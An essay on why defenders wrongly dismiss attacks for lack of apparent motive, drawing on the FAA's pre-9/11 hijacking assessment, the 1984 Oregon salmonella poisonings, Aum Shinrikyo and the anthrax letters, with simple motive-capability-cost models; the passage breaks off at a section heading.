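# "No one would bother": attacks dismissed for lack of a motive, and how AI threat models should weigh motive, capability and cost

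## The argument and what it assumes

The no-motive argument is that defenders can set a possible attack aside because no one would want it, profit from it or prefer it to an easier route. People use it wherever they assess threats, including in intelligence work, banking, public health, election security and, more recently, in deciding what an AI system must withstand. Defenders need some version of it, because almost any system has more weak points than its owners have the resources to fix. But attacks dismissed for lack of a motive do sometimes happen.

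In early August 1999 an intelligence office of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the risk that Osama bin Laden's organisation, al Qaeda, would hijack an airliner. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 and reported in 2004, thought the analysts' summary of the evidence was solid. The analysts listed a suicide hijacking among their main scenarios but judged it unlikely and called it "an option of last resort". They reasoned that it "does not offer an opportunity for dialogue" and so could not win the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric in prison in the United States, and other captive extremists. Two years later nineteen men hijacked four airliners, flew three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and killed nearly 3,000 people.

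The analysts had some evidence for their view. In December 1998, President Clinton's daily intelligence briefing reported that bin Laden was involved in a plan to hijack a plane and trade the passengers for prisoners, including Abdel Rahman. The analysts' mistake was to assume that every plot had the same aim. A national intelligence estimate had already warned in July 1995 that the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 wanted to kill a lot of people rather than achieve a more traditional political goal.

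### Three different claims

"No one would bother" can mean three things, and evidence that refutes one of them may leave the others standing.

"No one would bother" can mean that *no one wants the outcome*. This is a claim about every person who could carry out the attack, including people the defender has never heard of, so a single counterexample disproves it. In 2006 security researcher Harri Hursti reported a serious flaw in Diebold's touch-screen voting machines. Ed Felten and Avi Rubin noted in Princeton CITP's *Report Claims Very Serious Diebold Voting Machine Flaws* (2006) that 37 states had used the machines in the 2004 general election and that no earlier published study had caught this flaw. Diebold spokesman David Bear did not dispute that someone could exploit it. He answered that doing so would require "evil and nefarious election officials" who would sneak in and load software,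 and added, "I don't believe these evil elections people exist." Bruce Schneier quoted the remark in *Diebold Doesn't Get It* (2006) as a reason not to trust the company with elections.

An official of roughly that kind appeared fifteen years later. Slevin and Brown (2026), in *Colorado appeals court orders resentencing for former county clerk*, reported that Tina Peters, the clerk of Mesa County in Colorado, sneaked in an outside computer expert to copy her county's election system during a software update in 2021. In April 2026 the appeals court upheld her conviction and ordered a new sentence. The case matches Bear's scenario only loosely, because her offence was copying a system, not planting software on one. But it disproves the premise that no official with access to the machines would let an outsider reach them. The Colorado Secretary of State described her as trying to prove conspiracies,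 so a search for corrupt or greedy officials could easily have missed her.

"No one would bother" can also mean that the attack *would not be worth it*. The speaker grants that somebody might like the result, but claims that the gain is too small or the work and risk too great. Refuting this claim requires figures, such as the price of stolen goods, the hours an attack takes, or the sum a gang has already made. Pointing to wicked people does not address it. The figures also have to measure what the attacker values, since an attack that earns no money may be well worth it for the revenge or publicity.

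Or the speaker may mean that *an easier route exists*. The speaker then accepts that the attack would be worth making but thinks anyone with that aim would do something else first. Showing that the attack is profitable doesn't refute this ranking; one has to show that some attackers can't use the easier route, or that attackers took the harder one anyway. Defenders can also make the ranking out of date, because when they block the easy route, the next easiest takes its place.

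People seldom separate these claims. The FAA analysts made two of them within a few lines. "No opportunity for dialogue" means that the attack would not win the release of prisoners. "Last resort" means that attackers would try easier methods first, but al Qaeda's record was already evidence against that, because it had used suicide truck bombs by 1999.

### Threat models

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and what a defence must withstand. An attacker's motive is their reason to act, such as money, politics, protest or curiosity. Their capability is the skill, tools, access and materials they can use. Writers of threat models use the no-motive argument when deciding what to leave out.

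A threat model can legitimately leave some attacks out. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for engineers who write internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) wrote that a threat model should identify the threats that matter and explicitly rule others out of scope. They observed that nearly every system would fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. Their own model for the internet assumes an attacker who controls almost all of the network between two computers but has not taken over either computer. They excluded takeovers because a compromised computer is extraordinarily difficult to defend, without considering whether anyone would want to take one over.

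Rescorla and Korver define a threat model by the attacker's capabilities alone, so motive hardly enters it. When they describe a replay attack, in which someone records a message such as an order to trade shares and sends it again, they suppose that the attacker might do it "if only to inconvenience the victim" and require no stronger motive. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which sets standards for online login, takes the same approach in the attacker model for its FAPI 2.0 security profile. It grants attackers very broad capabilities and assumes that they will use them.

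Risk assessors have usually considered an attacker's motive, so the no-motive argument has a regular place in official methods. In a 2002 guide, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, told organisations to judge how likely an attack was by estimating the attacker's motivation, resources and capability. The motives it listed include challenge, ego and rebellion for hackers, and curiosity, revenge and money for insiders. A textbook passage reposted as OnWorks' *Likelihood of Occurrence* gives NIST's three-level likelihood scale, in which an adversary who "lacks motivation" is one mark of the lowest level. NIST replaced the guide in 2012. According to Rolling Thunder Security's summary, assessors using the revision consider an adversary's capability, intent and targeting.

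The 2002 guide also gives an example of ruling out a threat. An organisation with computers in a desert may leave natural floods off its list of threats, though a burst pipe can still flood the computer room. The organisation can base that decision on rainfall records, but there is much less recorded evidence about what strangers might want to do to a voting machine.

### Intent times capability

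The best-known formula for threat comes from the Cold War. J. David Singer, an American political scientist, published *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* in 1958 and wrote the relation as

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent.

Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the defence analysts' adage "threat = capability × intent" to Singer's paper on disarmament. If either factor falls to zero, so does the perceived threat. Singer proposed reducing capability by moving weapons into United Nations custody. Greenhough remarks that the Cold War threat instead fell to zero because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed.

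Singer gave a memorable form to an idea that intelligence agencies already used. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had put "Intentions and Capabilities" in the title of a 1947 paper on the Soviet Union. The pairing is still used, though the two are not always multiplied. *National Security Military Threat Assessments* (2025) describes British official bodies as using Singer's model and gives it as intention *plus* capability. The plus sign probably just means "and", because the same passage requires both elements for a threat. Actually adding them would make a different model, in which a state with a large army and no hostile intent would still score high.

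When threat is calculated by multiplying capability by intent, an attacker with no intent poses no threat, however capable they are. If both factors are scored from 0 to 10, an attacker with a capability of 10 and an intent of 0 poses a threat of 0, less than an attacker who scores 1 on both. The no-motive argument therefore requires evidence only about intent, because once intent is shown to be zero, capability makes no difference to the result.

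Multiplying capability by intent also makes the result depend heavily on the zero being correct. If the attacker's true intent is 1 rather than 0, the threat is 10 before the rise in capability and 1,000 after it. The more an attacker can do, the more a small error about intent matters. There is also a dispute about whether analysts should multiply the two at all, which directly affects how to write threat models for AI.

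People tend to leave out two things when they shorten the formula. Singer wrote "estimated" in front of both factors and "perception" after "threat", so his equation describes what an observer believes, and an observer can perceive no threat when there is a real one. He was also thinking of one state watching another, where the intent is that of a single known government. The no-motive argument covers everyone with access, so the estimated intent has to be zero for each of them.

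### The attacker's side

Singer's formula takes the defender's point of view. An attacker who weighs up costs and gains faces a different sum, and an attack is worth making when

*p* × *V* > *C* + *q* × *F*.

Here *p* is the chance of success and *V* is the payoff, as valued by the attacker rather than the defender. The full attack cost is what an attack takes in money, time and risk of punishment. *C* covers only the money and time. The expected punishment is *q* × *F*, where *q* is the chance of being punished and *F* is how bad the punishment would be. Capability is included through its effect on *p* and *C*, since a skilled and well-equipped attacker succeeds more often and spends less money and time on each attempt.

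Suppose a thief values a haul at $40,000 and thinks he has a one in five chance of getting it, so the attempt is worth $8,000 to him. Tools and time cost $6,000. He also sees a one in twenty chance of a penalty he would pay $60,000 to avoid, which adds $3,000. The total cost is $9,000, so he doesn't try. If cheaper tools cut the $6,000 to $4,000, the total falls to $7,000 and the attack becomes worth making, although he values the haul no more than before. A second thief with the same odds and the original costs, but who values the haul at $50,000, would also go ahead, because the attempt is worth $10,000 to him.

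The three versions of the no-motive argument make different assumptions about the inequality. "No one wants the outcome" means that *V* is zero or negative for everybody. "It would not pay" allows a positive *V* for some people but means that the left side is still below the right for all of them. "An easier route exists" can be true even if the inequality holds, because it means only that some other attack leaves a larger surplus. That rules out the original attack only if attackers have to choose between the two, and an attacker with enough time can do both.

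The condition "for everybody" is harder to meet when more people could make the attack. Suppose 10,000 people have the access it requires, and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding it worth making. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 per cent. A defender who knew a hundred of these people well and judged them all correctly could still be wrong about the attack, because any of the other 9,900 might make it.

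How much of the inequality can a defender actually see?

| Term | What a defender can observe | What a defender must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (*p*) | How often the defender's own testers get in | The skill and confidence of unknown attackers |
| Payoff (*V*) | Market prices, where the gains can be sold | The worth of revenge, publicity, belief or amusement |
| Money and time (*C*) | Prices of tools, hours the testers needed | What attackers already own, and how they value their time |
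| Expected punishment (*q* × *F*) | Legal penalties, arrest and conviction rates | The attacker's own estimate of the risk, and whether the penalty deters |

Cost and chance of success are the easiest to measure, because a defender can stage the attack. NIST's 2002 guide recommended doing this through penetration testing, in which testers approach the system as a possible attacker would. Payoff is the hardest to measure, except where the gains have a market price. Punishment is only partly a matter of public record. The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in *Deterrence and Perception* that a penalty's deterrent effect depends on its size and on how likely the other side believes it to be, and that one person's punishment may be another's reward. A suicide hijacker, for example, does not count death as a cost.

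This difference in what defenders can see mattered before September 2001. The 9/11 Commission argued that if the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had studied aircraft as weapons from the enemy's side, it would soon have found that the main constraint on such a plot was finding a suicide operative able to fly a large jet. That capability has visible signs. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona, and in August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. No one had set up the warning system to look for such signs. The Commission had the benefit of hindsight, which makes clues look plainer than they were. Still, investigators who asked about pilots would have known where to look, while those who accepted the FAA's judgement about motive had a reason to stop looking. Motive is not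 wholly hidden either, since the 1995 estimate had correctly inferred it from an earlier bombing.

### Which cases count

Each case in the following sections rests on two records. The first shows someone involved in the defence dismissing an attack on the grounds that attackers had no motive, stood to make too little profit or had easier routes. The second shows that attack, or something close to it, happening later.

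The FAA paper is an example of dismissing an attack for lack of a motive, but two other cases from before September 2001 are not. The report of a presidential commission on aviation security, set up in 1996 under Vice President Al Gore, never mentioned suicide hijacking, so it made no argument for dismissing it. Planners at the North American Aerospace Defense Command dropped a scenario in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon. They thought it unrealistic and a distraction from their exercise's main subject, a war in Korea, and neither reason concerns what an attacker would want.

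This rule selects for failures of the argument. When a dismissal proves correct, no attack follows, and hardly anyone writes it up. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, told the Commission that a warning of suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of reported threats, probably hundreds of thousands. Most of those threats came to nothing, and the people who dismissed them were right. Cases chosen this way can show how the reasoning fails and which of its assumptions is wrong, but not how often it fails, because that would take a count of the threats that no one ever carried out.

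## Salmonella in Oregon restaurants, 1984

In September and October 1984, at least 751 people who lived in or had visited The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 10,500, got food poisoning from the bacterium *Salmonella* Typhimurium. Members of a nearby religious commune had deliberately contaminated restaurant salad bars. Health investigators considered sabotage early on but rejected it, partly because they could see no motive. The FAA's analysts had used motive to predict what hijackers would do, whereas these investigators treated the lack of an apparent motive as evidence about what had already made people ill.

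### An outbreak with no common source

Török, Tauxe and colleagues (1997), who worked on the investigation, give the fullest account in *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination*. They reported that at least 45 patients went to hospital and nobody died. The local health department had recorded only 16 *Salmonella* samples of any type from 1980 to 1983, and no cases in the first eight months of 1984. Patients then fell ill in two waves. Among the 674 with a known date of onset, 88 fell ill between 9 and 18 September and 586 between 19 September and 10 October. The first wave involved two restaurants and the second ten. The health department closed every salad bar in town on 25 September, and new cases fell abruptly.

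Eight of the ten affected restaurants had salad bars, compared with three of the town's other 28. But investigators could not work out how the bacteria had reached so many restaurants. The suspect food was potato salad in one restaurant and lettuce in others. Investigators traced the supplies of eight affected restaurants in detail and found that no supplier had sold the same food to more than four of them. The two restaurants in the first wave had no supplier in common. Affected and unaffected restaurants used the same water. Investigators also found no cases among guests at 20 private banquets in two of the affected restaurants, although the same kitchens had prepared the banquet salad bars.

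That left the food handlers as a possible source. In a preliminary report of January 1985, investigators from the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) wrote that workers at most of the affected restaurants had fallen ill before the customers were exposed and might have contaminated the salad bars. The investigators could not say where the workers had caught the infection, and they found "no epidemiologic evidence to suggest deliberate contamination". CDC's *Case Study III*, a later training exercise for health officials and police, describes the team's conclusion more cautiously, stating that the team could neither prove intent nor rule it out.

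### Nine reasons for rejecting sabotage

Török and colleagues listed nine reasons why they had at first rejected sabotage. They fall into four kinds.

| Kind of reason | What the investigators thought | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | "No motive was apparent" | The attackers were rehearsing for an election |
| Motive | They found no disgruntled employee who might want revenge | Restaurant employees took no part |
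| Attacker behaviour | Nobody claimed responsibility or made demands | The attackers wanted secrecy |
| Attacker behaviour | Police found no pattern in the few reports of odd behaviour | Commune members had contaminated several restaurants |
| Attacker behaviour | Someone would have had to contaminate food repeatedly, and a saboteur would more likely strike once | The attackers struck some restaurants several times |
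| Precedent | They knew of no similar event, and of only two reports of anyone deliberately contaminating food with a biological agent | The Dalles became the precedent |
| Innocent explanation | A few employees fell ill before the known exposure of customers | The cause is still unknown, but may have been a failed early attempt |
| Innocent explanation | Other explanations relied on mechanisms that earlier outbreaks had documented well | Sabotage explained the main findings without several separate mechanisms |
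| Innocent explanation | Even thorough investigations sometimes fail to find a source | A criminal investigation found it |

The investigators acknowledged that the innocent explanations were more complicated than sabotage, but preferred them because each part was familiar from other outbreaks.

The nine reasons were also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Three of them were the absence of an obvious motive, a public claim and a grudge against an employer. These counted against an angry employee or an extortionist, but they were little evidence against a covert political group, because all three would be expected of a secretive attacker from outside the restaurants.

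### A rehearsal for election day

In 1981 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a large ranch in Wasco County, whose county seat is The Dalles. They incorporated part of it as a city, but a court challenge to the city's charter limited new building. Commune members believed that the election of county commissioners on 6 November 1984 would affect land-use decisions. According to testimony that Török and colleagues cite, they planned to make people in The Dalles too ill to vote. The September contamination was a test of that plan.

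The timing of the outbreak made the motive hard to see. The second wave peaked on 24 September, six weeks before the election, and anyone who caught *Salmonella* then would almost certainly have recovered by polling day. The investigators were right that the outbreak itself could hardly change the result, but they had not considered that it might be a trial run. In September the attackers learned whether the method worked, which was useful to them only because they planned to use it again.

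Local people feared that the commune would interfere with the election, mainly through fraud. In early September the commune began bringing in homeless people from cities across the country, and residents expected it to register them as voters. The poisoners meant instead to reduce the number of votes for the other side. Food Safety News' *Salmonella Bioterrorism* describes the poisoning as a fallback after the county challenged the new registrations. That order fits poorly with CDC's training case, which puts the first contamination in August, before the new arrivals. More probably the two schemes overlapped, so the apparently easier option of registering new voters did not rule out poisoning.

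Some residents suspected more than fraud. According to CDC, people told health officials during the investigation about suspicious behaviour near salad bars by restaurant employees and commune members. Most of these reports were rumours, but a few were very specific. Health staff then asked restaurant managers about disgruntled employees and learned nothing useful. They were checking for a familiar motive, revenge at work, but the residents' suspicions about the commune suggested a different one. The team did pass reports of suspicious events to the state police and the county sheriff, and the FBI reviewed the local inquiry.

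The attack planned for election day never took place. Food Safety News reports that the commune boycotted the election once it was clear that the homeless recruits would not be able to vote. Residents who suspected a plot turned out in record numbers, according to the Associated Press' *Bioterror attack haunts town*.

### Weaver's accusation

On 28 February 1985 James Weaver, a congressman from another Oregon district, told the House of Representatives that someone had poisoned the town. In the speech, *The town that was poisoned* (Weaver, 1985), he admitted that there was "no direct, concrete evidence" of sabotage and argued by elimination. He said that food handlers were an unlikely cause of outbreaks at eight salad bars in so short a time, because nobody could explain how the handlers had become infected except by eating from the salad bars themselves. He also stressed that the banquet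 guests had stayed healthy, although the same staff had prepared their food.

Weaver then described the commune's quarrels with the county, its leaders' threats and its well-equipped medical laboratory. He also repeated the testimony of William Hulse, the county judge, who had fallen violently ill after drinking water that commune members gave him in August 1984. Weaver asked for an intensive police investigation.

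He was right about sabotage and right to suspect the commune, but he hadn't worked out the motive. He called the poisoning "an act of violent hatred" and never suggested that it was practice for keeping voters at home. In his speech, motive was one part of a circumstantial case that rested mainly on the pattern of illness and on who was capable of causing it.

Parts of that case were weak. Weaver said that The Dalles had reported no *Salmonella* since 1978, although the health department had recorded those 16 samples. He said that no other salad bar in the country had been identified as the cause of an outbreak, but Török and colleagues describe one at an Oregon hospital cafeteria that made 26 people ill in August 1984. The banquets also had an innocent explanation. The CDC noted in its preliminary report, which Weaver himself put into the Congressional Record, that the banquet salad bars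 offered fewer foods and were open for less time.

Weaver remembered the public response as largely hostile. In *Has Any American City Ever Faced Biological Warfare?*, a 2001 History News Network article based partly on an interview with him, he recalled that people accused him of bigotry against a religious minority, students spat on him and the Oregon press vilified him. He said the Congressional Research Service had found only one sentence about the controversy in the press outside Oregon. In April 1985 the commune's medical association wrote to demand an apology, accusing him of hiding behind legislative immunity.

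His critics had some reason to object. A member of Congress had linked an unpopular religious group to a mass poisoning without direct proof, in a speech for which nobody could sue him. His request for a police investigation was easier to defend than his certainty that the group was responsible. Later evidence showed he was right, but a similar speech about an innocent group could have done great harm.

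### How the truth came out

The commune broke apart before anyone solved the outbreak. In mid-September 1985, shortly after his chief lieutenant, Ma Anand Sheela, and 19 others had left for Europe, Rajneesh held a press conference and accused them of several crimes. Food Safety News reports that he invited state and federal officials to investigate, and that a joint task force entered the ranch on 2 October. An official from the state's public health laboratory found a vial of *Salmonella* Typhimurium in the commune's clinic laboratory. It was indistinguishable from the outbreak strain in later tests.

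Members of the commune described the plot to investigators who were looking into wiretapping and immigration fraud. Two members were indicted for the restaurant poisonings in March 1986 and sentenced in July to four and a half years in prison. If the commune had not collapsed and investigators had not been looking into other crimes, the outbreak might still be recorded as having an unknown source. Cases like this make past attacks hard to count.

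Török and colleagues concluded that epidemiology can measure risk, find associations and indicate how contamination probably happened, but "cannot establish motive". This also limits what the investigators could infer from not finding a motive, because interviews about meals and symptoms, which work well for finding a contaminated salad, are a poor way to learn what a closed group is planning.

### Which reasons were sound?

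The argument from precedent was reasonable in 1984. Investigators knew of only two reports of deliberate contamination with a biological agent, neither apparently political, and ordinary food poisoning was common. Later investigators had less excuse for relying on that argument, but the CDC made it harder for them to learn of the Oregon case. It sent its findings to state health officials but did not submit them for publication, and its investigators later mentioned the risk that publicity might inspire copycats. They published in 1997, after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was found to have stockpiled and used biological agents.

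In The Dalles, the team had already traced the illness to salad bars but still had to explain how one strain had reached ten restaurants. The fact that many outbreaks go unexplained does little to explain that. Scientific American's *Hidden Dangers Lurking in Your Food* quotes an estimate that investigators identify a specific food in only about half of the outbreaks reported to the CDC.

The early illnesses among employees were evidence for an innocent cause, though further analysis weakened it. Eight restaurants had confirmed customer cases only in the second wave, and in January 1985 the team counted at least one early employee case at seven of them. The 1997 paper, using a slightly earlier cut-off date, found five such employees at four restaurants. It also found that 54 per cent of employees who ate from their own salad bars fell ill, against 30 per cent of those who did not, which suggests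 that the contamination that infected customers also infected many of the employees. However, matching strains were found in other Oregon outbreaks that year with no known link to the commune, so a natural source remained plausible.

The investigators had much less reason for their assumptions about how an attacker would behave. Someone who wants to frighten people or extract money has reason to claim an attack publicly, but a claim would have ruined a secret plan to keep voters at home. The FAA's analysts made a similar mistake when they assumed that hijackers would want to negotiate. The Oregon investigators also had little reason to expect a single strike. Signs of repeated contamination were compatible with sabotage, and the investigators treated them as evidence against it only because they assumed that a saboteur would not take the risk twice.

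Some invented figures illustrate how much the missing motive should have counted. Suppose the odds of sabotage were 1 to 1,000 before anyone looked at the details. Investigators would almost always see no motive after an accident, and might see none half the time after a covert attack, so seeing none cuts the odds to about 1 to 2,000. Suppose also that finding one strain in ten restaurants with no shared source is 200 times more likely under sabotage than by accident. The odds then rise to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. Ignoring motive would have given 1 to 5, or about 17 per cent. An accident is more likely in both cases, but neither probability is low enough to dismiss sabotage.

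The investigators were therefore right not to announce an attack, but they gave too much weight to the lack of a motive. Telling deliberate epidemics from natural ones is hard even for specialists with a method designed for it. *Recalibration of the Grunow–Finke Assessment Tool to Improve Performance* (Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre, 2019) found that the most widely used checklist had low sensitivity, meaning that it missed many deliberate epidemics.

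Török and colleagues recommended that when a large, unexplained outbreak suggests contamination unlike the established patterns, health officials should consider sabotage and ask the police to consider an independent investigation. This test does not depend on motive, and by January 1985 the CDC had enough evidence for the outbreak in The Dalles to meet it.

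## Terrorists and mass death: Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The commune members who poisoned salad bars in Oregon in 1984 wanted to make their neighbours too ill to vote, and nobody died. For about twenty years, the best-known view was that terrorists would not want to use disease or poison to kill on a large scale. Brian Michael Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, reached that view by thinking about nuclear weapons.

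### "A lot of people watching"

In the 1970s, weapons specialists disagreed about whether terrorists could build a crude nuclear bomb. Jenkins recalled in The Washington Times (2007) that he had no expertise in weapons design, so he studied what terrorists wanted instead. He presented his view to a California State Assembly committee in November 1975, in testimony titled *Will terrorists go nuclear?* In *Catastrophe Update*, the journalist Judith Miller dates his best-known sentence to that year: "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead."

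Jenkins saw terrorism as a way to gain attention and political leverage, and he thought a massacre would damage both. It could disgust the people a group claimed to represent, split the group and provoke a crackdown that threatened its survival. Jenkins (1977) also pointed out in *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* that a well-publicised hoax, or a failed raid on a nuclear plant, might cause almost as much alarm as a real bomb. These are two versions of the no-motive argument, that mass killing would not be worth it and that terrorists had easier ways to frighten the public.

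Part of Jenkins's evidence was that he knew of no criminal or terrorist group that had sought nuclear material for a weapon. American nuclear facilities had recorded 288 threats or violent incidents between 1969 and 1975, but 240 of them were bomb threats, and the only known casualty was a night watchman wounded by an intruder. The lack of known attempts was weak evidence about motive, because getting the material was the main obstacle to building a bomb, so a group that wanted one might have seen no way to start.

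Jenkins had better evidence in his observation that terrorists had not "gone to the limit of their existing nonnuclear capabilities". They could have killed far more people with the explosives they already had. When a group could kill more people and doesn't, that is evidence of what it wants. Jenkins suggested that the same reluctance to kill more people might explain, "apart from the technical difficulties", why terrorists had not used chemical or biological weapons.

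In the same 1977 speech he called himself a "prudent agnostic" and still favoured heavy security, because the consequences of being wrong were so serious. He also named exceptions. Some deranged individuals might well want mass death, though they were the least able to cause it, and new kinds of group might appear that nobody could yet identify.

Other people tended to drop the qualifications when they repeated the idea. In *Sedition on the television*, a 1976 article in *The Spectator*, Charles Foley listed among RAND's odder findings that terrorists "don't really want to kill". Jenkins himself remained more careful, and in Associated Press' *Analyst Says Terrorist Attacks Will Spread by Century's End* (1985) he said only that a chemical or biological massacre would not help *most* terrorist groups achieve their aims. That may well have been true, but an attack requires only one group outside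 that majority.

The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* calls the maxim the prevailing view before September 2001, though it was never unanimous. Jenkins later cited a 1985 poll in which most experts expected chemical terrorism by the end of the century, but they could have expected only small attacks and still agreed with him about massacres.

### How Jenkins changed his mind

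Jenkins had predicted in 1985 that the next generation of terrorists would be more callous. He and his RAND colleagues returned to the nuclear question in *The Threat of Nuclear Terrorism* (DeLeon, Hoffman and colleagues, 1988). They still thought serious attacks unlikely, but they noted that terrorists were increasingly attacking indiscriminately. Bruce Hoffman challenged the maxim directly in the 1990s.

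By 2006 Jenkins had revised his earlier claim, writing in *The New Age of Terrorism* that many terrorists now "want a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". The worst attacks of the 1970s had killed tens of people, those of the 1980s hundreds, and those of 11 September 2001 thousands. He thought the old restraints had worn away in long, brutal conflicts, as squeamish members left their groups and as ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism replaced political programmes.

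A further reason he gave was that terrorism had become so common that a group needed more deaths to make the headlines. Terrorists who wanted only an audience in both 1975 and 1995 could therefore have had a reason to kill more people by the later date. An analyst could have been right about their motive and still have misjudged what they would do.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s, did more than any other group to discredit the maxim. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse. Later he said that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* places the group's turn to mass violence after Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, in which it spent millions of dollars on its candidates and won hardly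 any votes.

After Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway, investigators for the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations estimated that the group had more than $1 billion in assets and 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide (*Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 1995). They wrote that its leaders were willing to kill hundreds of thousands of people and expected the group to emerge as the supreme power in Japan.

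The restraints Jenkins described did little to deter such people. Asahara had already learned from the election that he had no wider public to alienate, and a crackdown is less frightening to someone who expects the world to end. Violence even helped hold the leadership together. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the killings themselves, and Bleek observes that their shared guilt made it hard for any of them to leave.

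Aum tried biological weapons first. In 1990 members released what they believed to be botulinum toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport, two American naval bases and the headquarters of a rival religious group. In 1993 they tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo. None of these attempts is known to have harmed anyone.

The group did make sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994 members released it in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. They were targeting three judges who were about to rule in a land fraud case against the group. All three judges fell ill, and the court postponed its ruling. The attack was also a test of the weapon, like the Oregon poisonings ten years earlier.

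On 20 March 1995, Aum Shinrikyo members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The Senate investigators counted 12 dead and 5,500 injured. Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* gives a later toll of 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. Chemical weapons experts told the investigators that the attack could easily have killed tens of thousands if the group had not made mistakes.

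According to Japanese police evidence that the Senate investigators cited, Aum's leaders had learned that the police were about to search their premises, and their immediate aim was to disrupt the investigation. Four days after the attack, Asahara denied responsibility and claimed that he and hundreds of his disciples were themselves victims of poison gas. The maxim did not allow for mass murder by people who did not want the credit.

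### Off the radar screen

The Senate investigators found that American police and intelligence services did not fully understand the group's activities or intentions until after the subway attack. A senior law enforcement official told them, "They weren't on our radar screen". Senator Sam Nunn (1996), in *Terrorism Meets Proliferation*, said that if he had described the plot before March 1995, people would have called it "impossible".

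Both remarks describe inattention. Neither shows an agency considering Aum's motives and concluding that the group had none, as the FAA's analysts did with hijackers. Terrorism specialists made the explicit argument about motive, which plausibly made a group like Aum easier to overlook, though this is unproven. Japan's police had other reasons for moving slowly. Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw their investigations, told Asahi Shimbun that they could have searched the premises before completing their inquiries, because they already suspected that the group had sarin.

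In January 1995 an outside analyst, Kyle Olson, wrote that unnamed terrorists had attacked Matsumoto as a dry run and would use sarin next in the Tokyo subway. Suspicion had at first fallen on a local former chemical salesman, who was thought to have released the gas by accident while mixing weedkiller, but the chemicals in his house could not have produced it. Olson was able to give a correct warning without knowing who the attackers were or what they wanted, because someone had shown that they could make a nerve agent and had used it on people.

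### Why the biological attacks failed

For years little was known about the biological programme, because Japanese prosecutors had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) filled much of the gap through interviews with former leaders of the group, some on death row. Richard Danzig, who led the study, is a former US Secretary of the Navy.

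The failure came from a lack of practical skill, not a lack of motive. Aum had money, its own buildings, scientifically trained members and leaders who wanted the weapons badly enough to work on them in person. But the head of the biological work had trained on viruses and had little experience with bacteria. Danzig said at the study's launch that such work requires "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). One member fell into a tank of what the group took to be botulinum toxin, nearly drowned and showed no sign of botulism.

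Failure did not deter the group. "It's striking that they kept coming back to this", Danzig said. Fear of the police had more effect. When officers arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the group expected a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume the biological work until 1992. The risk of arrest delayed even people who hoped to start the apocalypse, but it did not change their goal.

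Nobody outside the group noticed any of this at the time. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from an Aum building, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. By 1994 Aum, a wealthy organisation, had been trying repeatedly for years to carry out biological attacks. An analyst listing such attacks that year would have had no entry for Aum, and might have taken the short list as a sign that nobody wanted to make them.

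Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, warns against reading too much into a single, very odd case. He thinks Aum's bungling contributed as much to its failures as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might get further. Asahara, by contrast, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

### The anthrax letters

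Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and to two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Five people died and 17 fell ill. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed what it called the largest investigation into a bio-weapons attack in US history. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone.

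Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Washington Times (2008) reported the motive officials proposed at the time: his vaccine work was failing, his mental health was deteriorating, and he may have wanted to show people how important the vaccine was. The newspaper added that nobody would ever know for sure.

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported in February 2011 that the scientific evidence could not definitively establish where the anthrax came from. The committee judged the genetic link between the letters and a flask in Ivins's laboratory weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The case against him therefore also depended on other evidence. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Documents* include a chart of his night hours in the laboratory, which bears on whether he had the opportunity. Evidence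 of skill and access can also mislead. Investigators had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom they later cleared.

If the official account is right, the attacker wanted to raise public concern about anthrax. A threat assessor looking for people who hated the United States or wanted mass death would have been unlikely to find him, since his job was to protect people from the disease. The case also fits Jenkins's original maxim, because the letters drew an enormous audience and killed far fewer people than the attacks a few weeks earlier. But it would have been a mistake to infer from the maxim that terrorists would not use biological weapons, since a person can use one without wanting a massacre, as the Oregon commune had already done.

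### Why there have been so few

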